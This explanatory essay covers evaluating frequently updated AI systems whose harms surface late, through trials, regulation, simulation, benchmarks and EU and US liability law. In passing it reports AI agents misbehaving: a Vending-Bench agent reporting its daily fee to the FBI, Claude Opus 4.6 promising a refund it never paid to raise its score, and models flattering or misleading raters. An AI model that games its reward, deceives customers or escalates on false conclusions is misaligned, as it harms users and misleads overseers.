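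Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the last. Adjusted for first-test scores, the Medly group's average was 13.95 out of 35 and the other pupils' was 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48).

The 30.7% attrition could bias this result, especially as more pupils dropped out of the control group (33.2%) than the Medly group (27.7%). To cancel the average benefit, Medly's missing pupils would need to have scored about six marks lower than the control group's missing pupils, which seems unlikely. A smaller bias could still account for part of the benefit. Medly paid for the evaluation, and AI marked the tests before teachers checked the marks. The trial is decent evidence that this version helped pupils answer questions on a topic they had just revised, but it didn't measure whether they remembered the material months later.

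Harrison and colleagues call the tutor a "moving intervention", meaning a particular combination of technology, teaching functions and classroom use at one point in time. They don't think every software update makes it a new treatment. The model and interface may change quickly, while functions such as feedback on errors last longer, and the aim of getting pupils to recall and correct their work may last longer still. They propose to treat the first trial's results as provisional, repeat the trial with other pupils and versions, and then study how the effects vary. If ten versions that all give feedback on errors raise scores by similar amounts, schools have some reason to expect the same of the eleventh.

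One trial of this size per version would estimate the average benefit well but would detect only large changes between versions. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.077, so the difference between two such trials has a standard error of about 0.11. If an update reduced the benefit from 0.33 to 0.12, the two trials would have only an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

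Comparing versions within one continuing trial avoids some of the problems of comparing results from separate trials. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, recommends platform trials, in which researchers add new versions as extra groups and retire old ones under a single set of rules. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) propose trials of systems that continue to learn from users while researchers monitor them. Under either design, researchers must still wait for outcomes, so exam results two years away would arrive after the tested version had been replaced.

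### Approving the way updates are made

Regulators can also approve a procedure for updating a product instead of reviewing every version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the agency's initial guidance to December 2024 and its final guidance to August 2025. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes its intended changes, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new marketing submission for each one.

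This approach relies on the tests to reject bad updates, but a test that looks sensible can fail to do so over a long series of updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the FDA's early proposals for such plans. Tests often allow an update to be slightly worse on one measure if it is better on another. Suppose an update lowers sensitivity, the share of sick patients the device detects, by 2.5 points and raises specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, by 1.25. The next update raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update may pass when compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*.

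In a simulation with proposals of this kind, Feng and colleagues tested each update only against the last approved version. After about nine approved updates, sensitivity had fallen from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. When each update had to pass tests against all previously approved versions, both measures stayed at about 78%, but on average only one update was approved.

Comparing every update with the original version also prevented the decline in this simulation, but it worked badly in another, where proposals got better for fifteen rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. A device tested only against the original ended at 74.9% on both measures, because it could lose much of its improvement and still pass. One tested against all approved versions ended at 79.9%.

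The stricter tests delay good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under the strictest policy and 79.0% when the manufacturer approved everything. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

The strict tests failed when conditions changed enough to reverse which version was better. In that simulation, the device ended with 63.3% sensitivity, while keeping the original would have given 77.3%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings (2020)* notes that this kind of protection against bio-creep requires the data to come from the same distribution throughout. A bank's customers and the economy rarely stay the same for that long.

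Feng and colleagues considered only devices approved for accurate predictions, and left out those judged by patients' outcomes. Even accuracy can take years to measure. In their example of a blood test for cancer, the developer checks the result against a diagnosis within 30 months. If the developer updated the test every two months, it would make fifteen updates before the first version's results were complete. An approval procedure would have to judge all fifteen by early signals, and any fault in those signals could affect them all.

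Evidence carried forward through a series of updates can weaken in the same way. If each of the hospital's models agrees with its predecessor on 95% of patients, the third update may agree with the trialled model on only 85%. The simple range would then no longer show that the third update beats ordinary care, even though each update looked minor. The hospital should therefore compare each new version with the one in the trial.

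### Who has to show that old evidence still applies

Reynolds (2026) writes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that rapid turnover "doesn't make evidence about an earlier model applicable by default". Companies may argue that they can't repeat a long study for every version and should be able to rely on the previous study. The cost of a new study is a reason to look for a cheaper one, but it doesn't affect whether two models behave alike.

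Reynolds thinks that after an update, evaluators need to revisit only those steps of the argument that depend on what changed. They can often reuse the definition of the task, the rules for choosing cases and the scoring method, but they need new evidence about the model's outputs if the model has changed materially. If the supplier won't say what changed or let the customer keep a fixed version, the customer should approve a narrower use. In some cases, rapid turnover makes the proposed use impractical.

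In an invented example from the paper, a law firm tests an AI research assistant on 200 requests about termination clauses. One memo still has a serious defect after lawyers review them, so the firm can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 2.35%, which meets its limit of 3%. Reynolds records the result for the assistant's next build as unresolved. The firm has no evidence that the new build is worse, but it hasn't yet shown that the new build meets the limit.

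The agreement method partly answers this objection, because it requires the new model's actual outputs and counts every disagreement as uncertainty. A company can use it only if it kept the trial's inputs, the old model's outputs, the random assignments and the outcomes, and can run the new model on the same inputs. Rerunning the inputs is straightforward for a scan or a blood test. In a conversation, however, the customer's next message depends on the chatbot's last reply, so the old record stops being a valid input once the new chatbot replies differently. To continue the comparison, the bank would have to predict how the customer would have answered.

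## Simulating long horizons before release

A simulator can supply the replies that real customers have not yet given to a new chatbot. The bank describes a borrower to a second language model, including the borrower's income, debts and habit of skimming the small print, and that model plays the borrower in conversations with the chatbot. A program then advances a simulated calendar, adds the occasional job loss or rent rise, and records who stops paying. A simulated year may take only minutes, so the bank can estimate missed payments before any real borrower has taken the chatbot's advice, while it can still change the version.

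A simulator also lets the bank return the same borrower to the same day in March and give different advice, which it can't do with real people. Suppose it runs 1,000 simulated borrowers through both versions, with the same job losses in the same months. Sixty default under both versions, 15 only under the new one and 5 only under the old one. The new version adds a net 10 defaults, about 2.2 standard errors. If the bank had used a separate 1,000 borrowers for each version, the same difference would be only 0.9 standard errors. The bank can also read the 15 conversations that went wrong only under the new version.

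These results are useful only if the simulated borrowers behave like real ones and the results concern the right kind of long horizon. AI researchers use "long horizon" to describe tasks that would take a person a long time, runs with many steps, and consequences that arrive late. An agent might finish a week's worth of programming in an afternoon. A loan recommendation takes one step and a few seconds, but its effects may not appear for a year.

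### Tasks that take people a long time

The best-known measure of long-horizon ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% *time horizon* as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times human experts on software tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a logistic curve. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

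1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the time horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and *b* at 0.8, a model has a 78% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 22% chance of completing a 200-hour one.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these results put the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

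The trend is more certain than the individual values. METR mostly estimated the human times for its new tasks instead of measuring them. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

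Task-completion time horizons don't measure late consequences. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The original tasks also have answers that a program can check as soon as the agent stops. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year, but the bank will still have to wait that year to see whether a loan defaults.

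The November update added some tasks that a program can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. It adds that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, which is the difficulty with loan advice.

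### Running a business for thousands of steps

Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, built *Vending-Bench* to test whether agents can stay on course through a long series of easy steps. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock. One run can use more than 20 million tokens.

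Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who attempted the task, but its worst run ended with $476, less than its starting balance. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. Typically the agent forgot an order or misread a delivery date, then got sidetracked and rarely recovered. In one run, the agent tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived, concluded that the business had failed, and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Failures didn't cluster around the point where the model's context window filled up, which suggests that memory limits were not the cause.

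Long runs expose faults that short ones miss. An agent with a 0.1% chance of going irrecoverably wrong at each step will complete 100 steps 90% of the time, but 2,000 steps only 14% of the time.

Andon Labs later released a harder version that simulates a year. The best average score rose from about $5,500 in November 2025 to about $8,000 in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first. Andon Labs also reported that Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund and never paid it. This raised its score, which counts only money.

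Some consequences in these tests arrive late, such as a delivery several days after an order. But the simulator's rules determine the effect of a late delivery, and every result that counts arrives before the run ends. The effects of advice on people are harder to simulate, because no one has a complete set of rules for how people respond.

### Simulated people who change over time

*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates children, teenagers and young adults who talk to an AI companion for 30 days, with up to seven exchanges a day. Its framework, TSJ (Theater-Stage-Judge), represents a user's state of mind as scores from 0 to 1 on traits such as separation anxiety. After each simulated day, a language model reads the conversation and adjusts each score by at most 0.2. Another model turns the scores into an inner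 monologue, which guides what the simulated user says the next day. If a companion encourages a simulated child to cling to it, the child can become more anxious about separation and cling more.

Shen and colleagues tested six companion models on 24 risks with three levels of user vulnerability, for 432 trials. A judge model scored each day's conversation from 0 (dangerous or deceptive) to 4 (safe and educational). The models scored worst on encouraging young adults to make their own decisions (1.92) and to spend time with other people (2.06). GPT-4o and Qwen3 did worse with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones, perhaps because open distress triggers safeguards that subtler signs don't.

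Shen and colleagues' main claim is that short tests overestimate safety. The share of trials in which the companion's average score so far was at least as high as its day-one score fell to between 37.5% and 55.6% by day 30, depending on the model. Nearly all of the decline came in the first 20 days, so they recommend simulating at least 20 days, or 140 exchanges.

However, this measure would fall even if the companions never got worse. Suppose a companion scores 4 on a random half of days and 3 on the others, throughout the trial. In the half of trials that start with a 4, the average drops below the first score as soon as the companion scores a 3, while in the half that start with a 3, it never does. The share of trials with an average at or above their first score therefore starts at 100%, falls quickly and levels off at 50%, close to the 47% average for the six models on day 30. A safer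 companion that scored 4 on 60% of days would level off lower, at 40%. Some of the companions may have deteriorated, but comparing average scores early and late in the trials would be a better test.

To check the judge, three experts in psychology, education and AI safety rescored 100 conversations without seeing its scores. Their agreement with the judge was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge therefore scores conversations much as experts do. The study did not follow any real children, so it doesn't show that a real child would change as the simulated one did.

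Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, built simulated users from chatbot histories donated by 22 adults, each history covering at least six months. They made 72 simulated users from each history, with the same circumstances but different tones and levels of health knowledge, for a total of 1,584. Every simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant that remembered earlier sessions. Halfway through, most went through a crisis involving anxiety, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and some returned to it later. With three types of crisis and three conditions, including one without a crisis, this made 14,256 simulations.

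After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's recommendations came before the user was ready for them, such as long-term plans for someone who still needed to calm down, compared with 2.3% in matched calm parts of the same conversations. Only 1.8% of sessions contained advice that clinicians would consider unproductive. But when the user did not bring up the crisis again, 83% of sessions in the anxiety simulations and 59% in those about suicidal thoughts lacked support that clinicians expected, such as following up or planning next steps. Evaluators who judge replies one at a time could easily miss such failures.

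Min and colleagues compared simulated messages with real ones from five users whose data they had set aside. Reviewers who didn't know which were which judged that 87.9% of the simulated messages and 88.0% of the real ones fitted the user's description. This is a good result for single messages, but it doesn't validate the course of a simulated recovery, which came from scripts. For example, each time a simulated user returned to the crisis, the script had a 50% chance of showing recovery, a figure the researchers chose. Min and colleagues did not measure wellbeing, and they consider simulation much better for auditing what an AI system would do than what a person would do.

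Researchers could use the donated histories for a stronger test by building the simulated user from the first four months of a history, then checking whether the simulation predicts what the person talked about in the next two months. This would test how the simulated person changes over time, though it would still not measure wellbeing.

### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

Developers can use simulated consequences to train a model as well as to test it. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate an answer when they read it, so their rating depends on how well they expect acting on it to turn out. A model can earn a higher rating by making them too optimistic. For example, a shopping assistant might tell a customer that a television has a feature it lacks.

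Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed an alternative in *RLHS*, which stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The model gives its answer, a simulator produces a plausible outcome, and the rater sees that outcome before rating the answer. In the television example, the customer would find out that the feature is missing and give the assistant a low rating.

Here is how this could change the bank's chatbot. Suppose raters at first give the five-year loan 4 out of 5, because the payments are small, and the three-year loan 3. They then see simulated outcomes, and give 4 if the borrower repays and 1 if the borrower defaults. If 20% of the simulated five-year borrowers default and 5% of the three-year borrowers do, the average ratings are

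five-year loan: 0.80 × 4 + 0.20 × 1 = 3.40

three-year loan: 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85

The chatbot would learn to recommend the longer loan if trained on the first ratings, and the shorter loan if trained on the later ratings.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. It served users substantially better than ordinary feedback, including in evaluations with people. They also show theoretically that hindsight can help even if the simulated outcomes come from the model's own picture of the world. The rating then depends on what happens in the simulation rather than on what the answer led the rater to expect.

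A rater can react only to consequences that the simulation includes. If the simulated loans end after twelve months, raters will never see a default in year three, and training will favour advice that merely postpones trouble. A bank that trains its chatbot on such ratings also needs to evaluate it with a different test, for the same reason that it shouldn't judge a model by a surrogate used in training.

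### Harms that the builders did not think of

Before the CAST trial, doctors could have built a simulator to test drugs for extra heartbeats. They would have programmed it to show fewer deaths when a drug suppressed the extra beats, so it would have shown a benefit from the drugs that killed patients in the trial.

Language models make this problem less severe, because a simulated person can respond in ways that nobody scripted. A simulated borrower might take out a second loan because the payments on the first are so low. But someone still has to decide what to measure. TSJ scores 24 risks, so it would probably miss a harm outside that list even if it appeared in the conversations. Language models may also imitate people inaccurately. If simulated borrowers read the terms more carefully than real customers do, the bank will underestimate the harm from confusing advice.

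When a customer complains about a harm that the bank hadn't foreseen, the bank can add a similar case to the simulator and test every later version of the AI system on it. Over several years this could produce a valuable collection of cases, even though the versions that caused the complaints are gone. But these cases would protect customers only from kinds of harm that had already happened to someone.

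Researchers have rarely compared simulated trajectories with real long-term outcomes, and neither study of simulated users did so. This is a large gap in the evidence because results from artificial tests can differ greatly from results in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large differences.

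### Ranking versions when the predictions are wrong

Defenders of simulation can reply that the bank only has to choose between versions, so it needs the right order more than the right numbers. If the simulator predicts default rates of 12% and 10% when the true rates are 6% and 5%, the bank will still choose the better version. In general,

simulated difference = true difference + (error for new version − error for old version)

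An error that is the same for both versions cancels out.

Some evidence suggests that model rankings are more stable than absolute figures. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on real users' chatbot messages and realistic rewrites of them. They counted how often each model broke rules against behaviour such as flattering users or failing to disclose that it was an AI. Models broke the rules more often in later turns of a conversation than in the first, but the pattern across models was similar. The ranking also hardly changed with a different judge model.

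The conversations had at most five turns, though, and the test measured what the models wrote rather than what happened to users. Ranking the models was also fairly easy, because violation rates ranged from 13.8% for Grok-4.7 to 67.3% for Grok-3. Banks more often have to choose between similar versions. Three Claude Opus models released between February and September 2026 had rates between 28.6% and 30.8%, and an error of a few percentage points could reverse their order.

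A simulator's errors don't cancel out when comparing two versions that differ in a way it gets wrong. Suppose simulated borrowers ignore the flattery that sways real ones. The simulator will be roughly accurate for a plain-spoken version but overestimate how well a flattering one will do, so it may wrongly rank the flattering one higher.

To show that its simulator can rank versions, the bank would need several versions with both simulated results and matured outcomes. Three versions are too few, because a simulator that ordered them at random would be right one time in six. With five versions, the chance falls to one in 120. Some of the five should be harmful, as when checking a surrogate index. The bank should save the simulator's predictions before the outcomes arrive and keep the simulator unchanged. Keeping it unchanged is easier with models whose weights anyone can download, such as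 those Min and colleagues used, than with models that only their developer can run.

Collecting real outcomes would be the hardest part, because detecting a one-percentage-point rise in defaults takes a holdback of about 16,200 borrowers for each version, or 81,000 for five versions. The bank advises only 6,000 customers during the two months a version is in use, so several banks would have to test the same versions and pool their results.

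## Holding the organisation responsible when versions are gone

Few banks can follow 81,000 borrowers to find out which of five chatbots does the least harm, but a court can decide who should compensate a customer without knowing this. The bank chose every version, decided how long to test it and made money from it. Both the bank and the developer usually still exist when the harm appears. If they have to pay for harm from any version they released, they have a reason to make the next one safer, even if nobody finds out which version was at fault.

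Companies also control most of the evidence. A borrower can't keep a copy of the bank's model, and may not know that it changed in May. A company can save money by keeping few records if customers bear the loss whenever records are missing. Shifting that loss to the company makes good records its best defence.

Holding the organisation responsible means that a claimant no longer has to prove in court which version of its AI system caused the harm, but usually still has to prove that one of them did.

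### Records that a later claim needs

An essay by tairc in *Version Drift* lists what evaluators should record so that others can tell which system they tested. A legal claim needs most of the same records, plus some about the person affected.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier, including the dated model behind an alias | Which model gave the advice? |
| Instructions, settings and safeguards | Did the fault lie in the developer's model or the bank's set-up? |
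| Tools and searchable documents | Did the system rely on a wrong or outdated source? |
| Logs of inputs and outputs | What advice did this person receive? |
| Dates on which the person used the system | Which versions could have affected them? |
| Preserved weights | How often does this model give that advice, and do other versions give it too? |

Preserved weights can't replace logs. Suppose a patient remembers a chatbot telling her to stop taking a medicine, but the company has deleted the conversation. An expert puts her question to the preserved model 1,000 times, and 30 of the answers contain that advice. The test shows that the model had a fault, but only a log or her own screenshot could show that she received one of the bad answers. A log alone would show what she read, but not whether such answers were rare. Rerunning her question once would prove little because, as tairc notes,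 Anthropic warns that identical requests can produce different answers even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

Keeping years of conversations also puts customers' privacy at risk. A company can reduce that risk by deleting the conversations sooner and keeping a small ledger of who used which version on which dates for longer. The company can then still tell which version a customer used, which an alias alone doesn't show.

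### What developers promise to keep

OpenAI and Anthropic let business customers choose a fixed model instead of an alias, but only until the developer retires that model. The six months' notice OpenAI gave in June 2026 is long enough to rerun a set of tests, but too short to wait for a one-year outcome and then investigate it.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It has also promised to write a report on each model when retiring it. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps go beyond anything seen at other AI labs. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus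 3*.

A company can preserve a retired model without letting outsiders use it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for ongoing and comparative studies, but says only that it hopes to make past models public again. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) write in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a provider of closed models would have to offer a choice of exact version, lasting access to old versions and some assurance that both can be trusted. They knew of no provider that did all this.

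A bank that uses a model with downloadable weights can keep its own copy. With a closed model, it depends on the developer's promise to keep a copy, which lapses if the developer goes out of business. Either way, the bank also has to save its own instructions, tools and safeguards.

### The new European liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new liability rules for products that first reach the European Union market or enter service from 9 December 2026. A 1985 law continues to govern older products. Under the directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

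Software counts as a product, even when people use it through the cloud. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as its manufacturer, so a firm with a branded chatbot is liable alongside the developer of a defective model inside it. The injured person can claim the full amount from either. If the firm rented models from three developers in a year, the customer doesn't need to know whose model was in use on a particular day to claim from the firm.

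The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) normally lets manufacturers escape liability if they prove that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these were within their control. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, manufacturers keep control for as long as they can supply updates. A chatbot company therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the first version was sound and a later update introduced the fault.

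Some updates legally create a new product because they count as a *substantial modification*. Where safety law has no test of its own, this means a change in performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and that creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. Whether an update counts as one affects how long people have to sue. Claimants have three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. They also cannot sue more than ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to emerge.

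If an assistant goes on sale in January 2027, the ten-year limit for claims about it expires in January 2037. If the company substantially modifies it in June 2030, the limit for the modified product expires in June 2040. A minor update doesn't restart the ten years, so someone injured by a minor update in December 2036 might have only a few weeks to sue. The company would therefore have a reason to call its updates minor and the claimant a reason to dispute that, and a court could hardly decide between them without a record of what changed.

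The European Parliament and Council also want courts to be able to treat a product as defective, without examining it, if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Their example was life-sustaining medical devices. Copies of one model's weights are more alike than any two pacemakers, so a successful claim about a version might help everyone else who used it. Each claimant would still need to show that they used that version. No court has yet had the chance to apply this to software under the new rules.

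### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

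A further presumption applies in technically complex cases where a defect or causal link would be excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or link is likely. The European Parliament and Council gave the inner workings of an AI system as an example, and did not want claimants to have to explain why those workings make the case hard to prove. The company can rebut all these presumptions, and would be in a much better position to do so if it had run a randomised holdback and found no added harm than if it had only test scores.

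These rules still wouldn't help the borrower in the running example. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell AI agents, and reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. A European borrower would have to rely on contract law, consumer-credit rules or a national law on negligence.

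Even when someone is physically injured, a company might argue that the harm came from information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the 1985 law that printing bad health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. A column in the paper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot generates its advice by running software, and courts will have to decide how much that difference matters.

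The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets rules for how companies build and monitor systems, and it doesn't give the borrower a right to compensation.

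### When the logs expire before the harm appears

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify substantial modifications (European Commission). Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (activeMind.legal). Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for companies that use these systems (European Commission). Financial institutions that provide such systems instead keep the logs as part of the records that financial law requires.

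None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first date will apply to a bank's scorecard if it is used to decide who can borrow, but a chatbot that only explains loans may not count as high-risk.

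Suppose a woman photographs a mole in March 2029 with a skin-checking app, a high-risk medical device, and the app rates it as harmless. The company replaces the model in April and deletes the March logs in September, once the six-month minimum has passed. In May 2030 a doctor diagnoses melanoma. If the woman learns then that the app was probably defective, she has until May 2033 to sue. The company would have had to keep its logs for 50 months instead of six to be sure of still having them when she sued.

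The court can order the company to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the logs no longer exist. The claimant could argue that this amounts to a failure to disclose and that the court should presume a defect. The company would answer that it deleted the logs lawfully. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that nobody yet knows how national courts will decide whether inadequate disclosure triggers the presumption.

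Her better argument may be that six months was too short a time to keep the logs. The AI Act requires a period suited to the system's purpose, and missed skin cancers can easily go unnoticed for more than six months. If the court agreed, she could argue that the company had broken a safety rule, which would support a presumption of defect on different grounds. This argument is also untested. The European Parliament and Council mention products that lack the required means of logging, but this app had them.

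Preserved weights could settle much of the dispute. She still has the dated photograph on her phone, and an expert could run it through the March model to see how the app rated it. This would work because an image classifier with fixed settings, unlike a chatbot, normally gives the same result for the same picture. If the company had kept only the newer model, a correct result from it would not show how the old one had rated the photograph. The company must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, as the software vendor Flux Point Studios points out, but those documents would describe the model's general performance, not the result she received.

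Monitoring after release could have found the problem sooner. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. If "system" means the app, the company has to keep monitoring through every change of model, and could follow up with users a year after each scan. If it means one version, monitoring might end before any missed cancer appears. The Commission has to publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, and could resolve the ambiguity by asking companies to track late outcomes from retired versions.

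### When a claimant can't identify the maker

American courts faced a similar loss of evidence over diethylstilbestrol (DES), which doctors prescribed from the 1940s until 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer, often more than ten years after birth. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and by the time the cancers appeared, few families could find out whose pills the mother had taken.

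In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a claimant to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother could have taken. Under this rule, called *market-share liability*, each company had to pay damages in proportion to its share of that market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question. If the pills are identical, a company that sold 20% of them caused about 20% of the injuries and, over many cases, pays about 20% of the damages, although not necessarily to the people it injured.

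AI models are not identical, so the same rule can charge companies the wrong amounts. Suppose ten million people use assistants from three developers and nobody can tell afterwards who used which:

| Developer | Share of users | Injuries per 10,000 users | Injuries caused | Injuries it pays for by market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 300 | 600 |
| C | 20% | 6 | 1,200 | 400 |

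Developer A pays for twice the harm it caused, while C pays for only a third of the harm it caused. C also has little reason to improve. If it made its assistant as safe as the others, it would prevent 1,000 injuries but pay for only 200 fewer. This example shows why courts have mostly refused to extend market-share liability to products that vary in risk, such as asbestos and lead paint.

A court could instead adjust each developer's share for how dangerous its model was. C would then pay 60% of the damages, which matches the share of injuries its model caused (1,200 of 2,000). If the models' weights had been preserved, experts could compare how often each model gives dangerous answers, but they would still have to estimate how many of those answers led to injuries.

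Most claims over AI don't need *Sindell*, because the user knows which company provided the assistant, but they may not know which version they used. If one of the company's six versions that year was defective and all six were used equally, a customer who used the assistant once has a one-in-six chance of having used the defective version. A court that required proof that the customer more likely than not used that version would reject every such claim. Charging the company a sixth of each loss would make it pay about the right total, but a ledger of the dates each version was in use would identify the right customers and make this compromise unnecessary.

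### The GPT-4o lawsuits

The lawsuits over GPT-4o are against OpenAI, which removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April allege that GPT-4o's design contributed to his death. OpenAI denies that it caused the death. Seven more suits involving GPT-4o followed in November 2025. Records of conversations with the model still exist, and the Raine complaint quotes them at length.

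The name "GPT-4o" doesn't identify a single version. Michaelov and colleagues list three dated GPT-4o models available to developers, and add that OpenAI has not always announced its changes to ChatGPT or released them to everyone at once. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew one GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model too flattering. That update came out two weeks after the boy's death, so it can't have contributed, even though flattery is among the faults the family alleges. To establish which version he was using, a court would need the dates of his conversations and OpenAI's record of what it was running for his account.

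State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. State consumer-protection laws generally let them seek penalties for misleading claims about a product's safety, often without proving which version harmed which customer. Courts can therefore punish deception without deciding how much harm each version did, but families who want compensation still have to address causation.

### Using an update as evidence

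If OpenAI makes a model less flattering after a user is harmed, the user's lawyers will want to tell the jury that the company fixed the fault. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops them from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists so that companies can make repairs without creating evidence against themselves. Lawyers can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes it.

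California's rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that it doesn't apply to strict liability claims, which don't depend on carelessness. This matters for the GPT-4o suits in California's courts, which include some strict liability claims. In Europe, a later and better version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective, but a court may consider it along with other evidence.

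Delayed harm makes the federal rule harder to apply, because the rule protects measures that would have made an *earlier* injury less likely. The borrower followed the chatbot's advice in March, the bank replaced the chatbot in May, and the borrower defaulted the next year. If the injury happened when the borrower followed the advice, the replacement is a later repair and the rule protects it. If the injury was the default, the replacement came first and the rule may not apply.

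### Paying for harm that the system may not have caused

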